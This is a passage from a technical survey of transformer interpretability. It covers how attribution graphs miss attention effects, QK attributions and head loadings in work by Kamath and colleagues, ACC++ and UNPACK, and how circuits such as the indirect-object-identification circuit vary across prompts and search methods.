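a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. If a_s is 2 and w_st is 0.3, the edge is 0.6. Apart from a constant, the edges into a feature add up to its total input, which must pass a threshold before the feature becomes active.

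Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features for outputting that word's first letter and ends at the answer. The full graph can have millions of edges, so they keep only the most influential nodes, typically a tenth of the total. This pruning loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains.

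Because the graph describes a modified model, they also tested it on the original. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The same changes to both models had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

### What the frozen pattern hides

In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend. The graph cannot include that effect, because changing a feature in the modified model does not change any attention pattern.

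On the sequence a, b, c, a, the toy induction head gives b a weight of 0.95. Replacing the first a with another token reduces that weight to 0.25. With the pattern frozen, b gets nearly all the credit for the head's output, and the head's connection to position 1 has a weight of only 0.02. The first a made the head attend to b, but no edge represents that effect.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

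*I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*

The model continues with "Sally", and the graph contains a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to that answer. The graph does not show why the model copied this word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, and note that older methods for small models could explain this example.

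Later work on transcoders has the same omission. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports graphs in which more influence passes through features and less through error terms, but its transcoder still replaces only the feed-forward layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses similar graphs and notes that the direct effects are exact but exclude any effect of a feature on the attention patterns.

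### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing information in July 2025. They start from the attention score before the softmax, x_iᵀ B x_j, where B is the head's fixed QK circuit. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few active features, turn the two vectors into

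x_i = Σ_m a_m f_m + r_i,  x_j = Σ_n c_n g_n + r_j

The vectors f_m and g_n are the directions of the features at the query and key positions, and a_m and c_n are their activations. The remainders r_i and r_j contain a constant bias and whatever the features fail to reproduce. Multiplying out gives

x_iᵀ B x_j = Σ_m Σ_n a_m c_n (f_mᵀ B g_n) + terms with r_i or r_j

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Each one is the amount that a pair of features, one at each position, adds to the score. The bracket depends only on the QK circuit and the feature directions, so only the activations change from prompt to prompt. If a hundred features are active at each position, one score has 10,000 terms, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

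One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features stand out. A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The numbers in this table are invented, but follow the pattern that Kamath and colleagues describe:

| Query feature | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of aunt or uncle |
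|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The four terms add up to a score of 7.3. If the head were matching a single property, the table would have rank one, and the two small entries would have the same product as the two large ones. The large entries multiply to 12 and the small ones to only 0.02, so the head is making two separate matches at once. Kamath and colleagues also found weaker contributions, including one from the query bias that gave the head a general preference for names.

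### Each head's share of an edge

A model has many heads, so a researcher also has to know which of them carried a given edge. For two features in adjacent layers, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t (f_tᵀ W_O^h W_V^h f_s) A^h_ij

where the source feature s is at position j and the target feature t is at position i. Each term is one head's contribution, which Kamath and colleagues call its head loading. A head can attend strongly and still contribute little. Let both activations be 1. A head with a fixed factor of 3 and an attention weight of 0.3 has a loading of 0.9. Another with a fixed factor of 0.2 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of only 0.18.

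This calculation does not work well on the original attribution graphs, whose edges can span many layers. At each layer, information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, that is 13 options at each layer, so an edge spanning ten layers has 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, possible paths. Cross-layer transcoders do not solve the problem, because their features can also be many layers apart.

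Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing features in the residual stream at every layer, which they call checkpointing. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, so in this example it has 12 loadings, and a single chain of features across ten layers has 120. But edges through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear. The method estimates them from gradients, and these estimates may hold only for activations close to those on the original prompt. Two alternatives that put features in the attention layers produced larger errors overall.

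Researchers explain an edge by finding the heads with the largest loadings, then looking up those heads' QK attributions for the two positions. This can still involve dozens of heads, though far fewer in models with sparse attention, such as those of Draye and colleagues.

### Copying "Sally"

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method shows that the heads that copy "Sally" to the end of the prompt use two heuristics, attending to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. They attend to "Sally" because earlier heads have marked it as an aunt's name. Those earlier heads attend from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt", mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matches a feature for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

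This resembles an induction head, but the match depends on what the words mean as well as which tokens they are. Kamath and colleagues did not examine the effect of position, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

To test the explanation, they reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at the "Sally" position, but only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, so this is strong evidence that the features help direct their attention.

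A French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small) gave a similar result. A few heads carried the influence from features for "small" to features for "large". When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in these heads' queries, the model became less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which are closer in meaning to "petit".

### Choosing an answer

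In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question, which does not explain why the model chose that option.

The QK attributions show that the heads carrying this edge respond to "correct answer" features at the key position. Part of this response comes from the constant bias in the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The response is stronger when query features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C. The model's answer changed, as expected if the heads use these features to choose.

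The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for the year 1945 with features for the end of the war in the question. But much of the input from other positions comes from error terms, so Kamath and colleagues could not tell from the trace how the model recognised that the date was right.

### Checking a statement

The third case shows that the same edge can have different effects depending on which head carries it. The model is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and answers "Yes", but it answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this.

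In both versions, the graph traces the answer back to features on "banana". These lead to a "plausible properties" feature in the yellow version and a "discordant statements" feature in the red version. The slight differences between the banana features in the two prompts don't explain the different results, but the attention heads that carry the edges do. One group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and contributes to the "plausible properties" feature. Discordance heads attend when the two don't fit, and contribute to the "discordant statements" feature.

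In the QK attributions, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of concordance heads and lowers those of discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" do the opposite. On the yellow prompt, the researchers reduced one "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

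Scaling up the output of just one such head could also change the answer, but this doesn't show that the model normally depends on that head alone. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

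The same heads help check "18+5=23". A feature for numbers that increase in steps of five is active at "23" and matches the "5". Here too, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum.

The two groups also differ in their weights. The eigenvalues of the QK circuits tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. Positive values favour matches between similar vectors, and negative values favour mismatches. Here the weights confirm what the heads do, but the researchers found the heads by tracing a prompt.

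### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a score, but the head uses the weight that the softmax computes from all the scores. If a head gives the correct position a score of 3 and two other positions a score of 0, raising one of the zeros to 5 cuts the correct position's weight from 0.91 to 0.12, even though no term in its own score has changed.

A large term can also have no effect on where the head attends, even if it appears at the top of a sorted list. Without position encoding, the interaction between a query feature and the constant bias in the keys adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it.

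Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they must search them by hand to find which competitors matter. Anthropic's follow-up study in May 2026 had the same limitation. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note that a head could attend to A when A is present and otherwise to B, by giving A higher scores. They studied only one pair of positions at a time, so they could not have seen such a rule.

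The ACC++ method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* takes the competition into account by working with the softmax weight itself. To explain why a head attends from one position to another, it goes through these steps:

1. Divide the vector at the query position into the outputs of all earlier components, such as heads and feed-forward layers.
2. Project each output onto each singular direction of the head's QK circuit. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
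3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, given the scores of all competing positions.
4. Remove the candidates in order of importance, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates are the explanation. The method does the same on the key side, then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that sent the signals. It needs only one run of the model and no trained dictionary of features.

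The researchers tested ACC++ on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice". An earlier version of the method, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, produced graphs with an average of 688 nodes and 7,086 edges in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. ACC++ reduced these averages to 87 nodes and 215 edges, so many of the earlier connections were unnecessary for explaining where the heads attended.

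A language model then tried to describe each signal in a short phrase. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if its description fit texts where the signal was strong reliably more often than it fit random texts, which is a fairly weak criterion. By this measure, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The lower figure for Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three, suggests that small graphs may still be hard to understand in larger models.

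### Compensation by other heads

Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads to stop the model copying "Sally". When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads constant, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They think that later heads normally compensate, so if one head stops attending to "Sally", another may start.

Experiments that remove a single head are hard to interpret because later heads can change their attention patterns and take over its role. Freezing those patterns prevents this and gives a clearer measure of what the removed head contributed. But the real model would have compensated, so the result may overstate how much the model depends on that head. Comparing results with and without freezing shows how much compensation there is, though Kamath and colleagues left a detailed study for later.

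### One linear graph for all components

Attribution graphs treat attention and feed-forward layers differently, with frozen patterns for one and a trained substitute for the other. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, describe both with the same formula:

φ(S) U

S is a list of scores, φ turns them into selection weights, and U contains the values that the layer adds up. In attention, each score corresponds to a position in the text and φ is the softmax. In a feed-forward layer, each score corresponds to a hidden unit, φ is the activation function, and the values are stored parameters. If we hold all the selection weights constant at their recorded values, the whole model becomes a linear graph, and no transcoder is needed.

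Chen and colleagues' algorithm, UNPACK, starts from an answer and passes credit backwards through this graph. It also credits the components that produced the attention scores, which an ordinary attribution graph does not. At each head, it divides the credit for a source position equally between the query, the key and the value, then divides each share among earlier components. If the credit is 0.9, each branch receives 0.3. Two components that added 4 and 2 to the score through the key would receive 0.2 and 0.1.

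The equal division is a convention, although Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under other choices. They checked the method on the task of choosing between Alice and Bob. Earlier intervention experiments on GPT-2 small had found that some heads copy a name to the answer and others suppress the repeated name by changing the copying heads' queries. For three copying heads on each of 100 prompts, UNPACK always found suppressing heads among the sources of the queries, usually ranked first, but found them among the sources of the keys in only 48 per cent of cases.

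However, credit does not always indicate causal importance. Components in the model's first layer received a lot of credit even on control prompts with no repeated name, while most of the components identified in the intervention experiments appeared much less often there. This may be because UNPACK divides up raw scores, so a component that raises every position's score equally gets credit for an effect that the softmax cancels. Chen and colleagues could separate the two kinds of component only by comparing matched prompts, which are not available for every task.

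They also measured how much a component's contribution to the scores varies between positions, which excludes anything it adds equally to all of them. They compared this variation with the damage from hiding the component's output from all later attention layers, and made a similar comparison for feed-forward layers. Within a layer, the rank correlations were between 0.72 and 0.96 in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The measure is therefore a good guide to which components matter on average, but the test used ordinary text and did not cover explaining a single answer.

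### Frozen attention in image generation

Freezing the attention pattern remains common because it gives exact linear effects and keeps the computation manageable. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied attribution graphs to FLUX.1, a transformer that turns random noise into a picture in several steps. FLUX.1's attention layers connect the words of the prompt with patches of the image. *DifFRACT* replaced feed-forward layers with transcoders and kept the attention weights from the recorded run.

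Mazur and colleagues' graphs can show that a feature of the word "red" influenced part of an image, but not why that part attended to "red" instead of another colour in the prompt. This limitation matters for explaining how the generator matches colours to objects, the problem that led von der Malsburg to propose rapidly changing synapses in 1981. Mazur and colleagues describe their findings on this problem as candidate mechanisms. They test their explanations by changing features and letting the generator recompute its attention, so the attention patterns can change too.

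Even with attention frozen, building a graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes and about 40 minutes on one high-end processor. A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes before the researchers combine copies of the same feature at different positions. The graph explains that feature at only one position and step.

### Units for attention

A transcoder divides a feed-forward layer into simpler parts, but researchers have no equally good way to divide an attention layer. Luger and colleagues discuss several attempts. Some keep the model's own attention patterns and look for features in the heads' outputs. Another, Low-Rank Sparse Attention, learns new QK circuits, each shared by a group of features. All of them give each feature a single output direction, so a behaviour such as copying any token has to be split across many features.

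Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, focus on the attention scores instead. They divided the space shared by queries and keys into parts with only a few dimensions each, and found that some of these parts in language models correspond to categories of meaning. Such parts may describe a head more compactly than thousands of feature pairs.

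### Beyond the traced prompt

Tracing can explain an attention pattern that looks arbitrary from the words alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The QK attributions showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a" because an earlier head had copied it there from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head seemed to be responding to a country that did not fit the rest of the text. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

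But such an explanation may cover only part of what a head does. The head that selects multiple-choice answers was most active on texts that contained no multiple-choice questions. It also copied relevant content in dialogue and classification tasks, where the matching features were different. Luger and colleagues think these may all be cases of one general behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

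Another head connects the two parts of a year that the tokenizer splits, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way. When the researchers tried each of these years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the attributions for individual years had suggested that it handled all of them.

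## Comparing circuits across prompts

Since a transformer computes its connections from the input, a circuit traced on one prompt may not hold on another. Two prompts can differ in which attention heads matter and in which edges between them are active (an edge means one component uses another's output). A head can also matter on both prompts but do something different on each. Studies that each measure only one of these differences can seem to contradict each other.

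Researchers often compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges (or heads) the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, their index is 50/150, or about 0.33.

### One graph for fifteen templates

Much of this research starts from a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found in GPT-2 small. The task is the one in the Alice and Bob prompts, called indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such prompts. The circuit works in three main steps:

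1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name is a repeat and record where it first appeared.
2. At the last token, inhibition heads pick up this record and change the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The whole circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, including a few that lower the correct answer's score.

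Wang and colleagues made their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names. To measure the effect of a path between two components, they replaced the signal along it with the signal from a prompt that had the same wording but three unrelated names. They looked for the paths whose replacement most reduced the model's preference for the correct name, averaged over many prompts. To test the resulting circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts from the same template. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference.

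The averaging hides differences between prompts. A path that adds 4 to the preference on half the prompts and nothing on the rest has the same average effect as one that always adds 2. The correct name also comes first in some prompts and second in others, and the graph combines both cases.

Redundant heads cause another problem. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the preference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but it was still incomplete, even for one narrow task. A further search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

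### Prompts that repeat the answer

The circuit finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, so it should fail when both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by adding sentences such as "Mary was happy" before the final one, using 200 prompts of each kind. In the table, preference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's.

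| Mentions of the correct name | Full model's preference | Original circuit's preference | Edges in a new circuit for these prompts | Share of them in the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 110 | 100% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 120 | 92% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 130 | 85% |

The original circuit outperformed the model it was meant to explain only because of how the researchers tested it. The test replaced every path outside the circuit with an average, including the paths that would have signaled to the inhibition heads that "Mary" was also repeated. This left the heads with only "John" to suppress, so the circuit was unlikely to choose the wrong name.

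The circuit hardly changed by the usual measures. The new circuits used the same 26 heads and had ten more edges for each additional mention of the correct name. The original circuit could not have included those edges because they begin at tokens absent from the original prompts.

The behavior of some heads changed more. In the full model, one inhibition head now divided its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". An earlier head attended mostly to whichever name came first in the text, and the model did better when that name was correct. The graph is the same for both orders, so it does not show this difference.

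### The same heads in different tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with a task that lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The comparison used the larger GPT-2 Medium and 1,000 prompts for each task. Of the 32 heads that ranked among the most important for at least one task, 25 did so for both, a Jaccard index of 0.78.

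The same mover heads copy the answer in both tasks, but they receive different signals from other heads. In IOI, the inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads supply information about which object the question refers to.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The fourth head acts directly on the answer, so some of this gain is unsurprising, but redirecting only the three inhibition heads still raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from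 the IOI circuit. The experiment shows that the same parameters can give a much better answer when a few attention patterns change, though it is not a practical way to improve the model because someone has to know which colours are wrong.

Other tasks share much less. Merullo and colleagues note that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with a circuit for choosing a later year. In Pythia-160M, *Beyond Patching* (2026) identifies six heads in the last attention layer that each matter mainly for one task or family of related tasks. So a model can have general-purpose heads, such as those in Claude 3.5 Haiku that check both colours and sums, as well as specialised ones.

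### How the method affects the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they removed whole heads or single edges, and in whether they replaced the missing signal with an average or with the signal from another prompt. A circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour, was highly sensitive to such choices.

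The choices also affect what the circuit has to do. If researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over prompts from one template, the average still contains the template's grammar, so the circuit only has to supply the name. If they set everything outside it to zero, the circuit has to supply the grammar too. Miller and colleagues also point out that the IOI circuit is defined by its edges, but that Wang and colleagues tested it by removing whole heads.

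Scores for single prompts have a further weakness. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the measure

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q is how far the output shifts when the prompt changes, for example from "book" to "books". Suppose the shift is 0.80 in the model and 0.84 in the circuit. Then U is 0.05, which is very good. If the shifts are 0.01 and 0.05, U is 4, although the gap is the same. Wu and colleagues found values as high as 20 on individual prompts and traced most of the extreme ones to this division by a small number.

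Automatic methods can also lose information by summing an edge's effects over all token positions. An edge that raises the correct answer by 5 at one position and lowers it by 5 at another gets a total of zero. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured this on IOI in GPT-2 small in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). Preventing this cancellation changed 17.1 per cent of the edges ranked in the top 1 per cent, whereas switching to a different subset of the data changed only 3.9 per cent. The opposite mistake, in which edges with small effects at many positions outrank edges with one large effect, was about as common.

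Haklay and colleagues therefore score each edge separately at each position. To combine prompts of different lengths, they match words by their role, so "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. On 500 prompts about the year an event ended, this gave similarly faithful circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

### One circuit for each prompt

More recent studies avoid averaging over prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* used ACC++ to trace a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. The prompts had 15 wordings and both name orders. The researchers grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance, counting two edges as the same only if they also carried their signal along the same singular direction.

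In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups based on the wording. A single averaged graph therefore combines several distinct circuits, and which prompts have similar circuits depends on the model.

One name mover in GPT-2 small, head 9.9, shows how a head can stay in the circuit while its inputs change. When the correct name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, so head 9.9 attends to it. When the correct name comes first, that mark would point to the wrong person, so the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. The signals arriving at its query in the two cases had a negative cosine similarity. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive. Some difference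 would also follow from Wang and colleagues' original account, in which the inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name's first appearance, because that position changes with the name order even if the mechanism stays the same.

mGPT, a multilingual model, showed a similar pattern on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The languages shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The circuits grouped by name order first and by language second, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits. This last result is tentative because four languages give only six pairs to compare.

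Wu and colleagues found even sharper differences with a method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients. They took 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb, and found a circuit for each prompt. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Circuits for IOI and a year-comparison task also depended on the template, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

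Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. This matters for anyone who wants to control a model by changing a circuit. In one of their examples, a change based on a circuit from another prompt was meant to make the model favour plural verbs, but it made the model favour singular ones.

They also tested whether the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues use one circuit for all templates, and found that the models do not. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean only that each remaining part serves more functions.

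All of these models are small by current standards. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) studies IOI in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using 500 sentences for each, but it mainly compares model families.

### Different edges, same result

Two circuits can share few edges and still compute the answer in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* using a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran three searches for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which produced 75 circuits.

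The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band also worked in place of those from another.

Repeating the search within the same band also gave different edges, which suggests that the method was choosing among equally good circuits. If either of two paths is enough to produce the answer, a method that removes one edge at a time can delete the first path without harm but must then keep the second. A slight change in the prompts can change which path is deleted, so the two circuits contain different paths even though the model is the same.

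*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar effect in Gemma-2 2B. The method selects features that are more active on target prompts than on comparison prompts, then uses them to steer the model. For toxic text, changing only the comparison prompts lowered the Jaccard index between the circuits' edges to as little as 0.07, yet the steering vectors stayed fairly similar and had similar effects. But for sycophancy, which was measured with multiple-choice questions, the method failed completely when the comparison texts weren't in that format.

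### Telling rewiring from redundancy

These results could mean that a model has a fairly stable set of heads, which each input connects differently. Merullo and colleagues' colour task and the two name orders in IOI fit this interpretation well. The results could also mean that much of the variation comes from the search method or from redundant heads, as in the copying task.

Low edge overlap is compatible with both, so researchers have to test whether a circuit works on prompts other than those it came from. Let A and B be two kinds of prompt. One can find a circuit on A, keep only its own edges, and run it on new prompts of both kinds:

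| Explanation | Edge overlap between A and B | Circuit from A on new A prompts | Circuit from A on B prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input changes the wiring | Low | Works | Fails |
| The method chooses among redundant paths | Low | Works | Works |

The comparison also needs the reverse test, from B to A, and several searches on fresh samples of A to measure how much the edges vary by chance. Each test must keep only the circuit's own edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept all the other outgoing edges of a circuit's components, the circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which is enough to hide a real difference.

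Transfer tests do not all agree. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant of a task and 200 to test it. The variants differed in prompt structure; one, for instance, added a third person to the IOI prompt. Circuits transferred in fewer than half of the pairs of variants, and in some pairs neither circuit worked on the other variant. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the vocabulary and found broad transfer. A plausible explanation is that wiring depends more on a prompt's structure than on its vocabulary, but the two studies also used different search methods.

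Their failure to find a difference is more convincing because they checked that their tests could detect one. They trained small transformers to follow one cue by copying from the prompt and another by answering from memory. By removing components, they confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the circuit comparison detected this difference.

A circuit's successful transfer to new prompts can still be misleading. Nainani and colleagues' original circuit gave the right answers on the changed prompts because the test had blocked the distracting information. A circuit should therefore reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Two tasks may also share only their last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both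 tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or only help produce the answer.

Both interpretations can be right at different levels of detail. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edges between whole components and did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. The differences found with ACC++ at head 9.9 are in the signals an edge carries, so a test that only keeps or removes whole edges could miss them.
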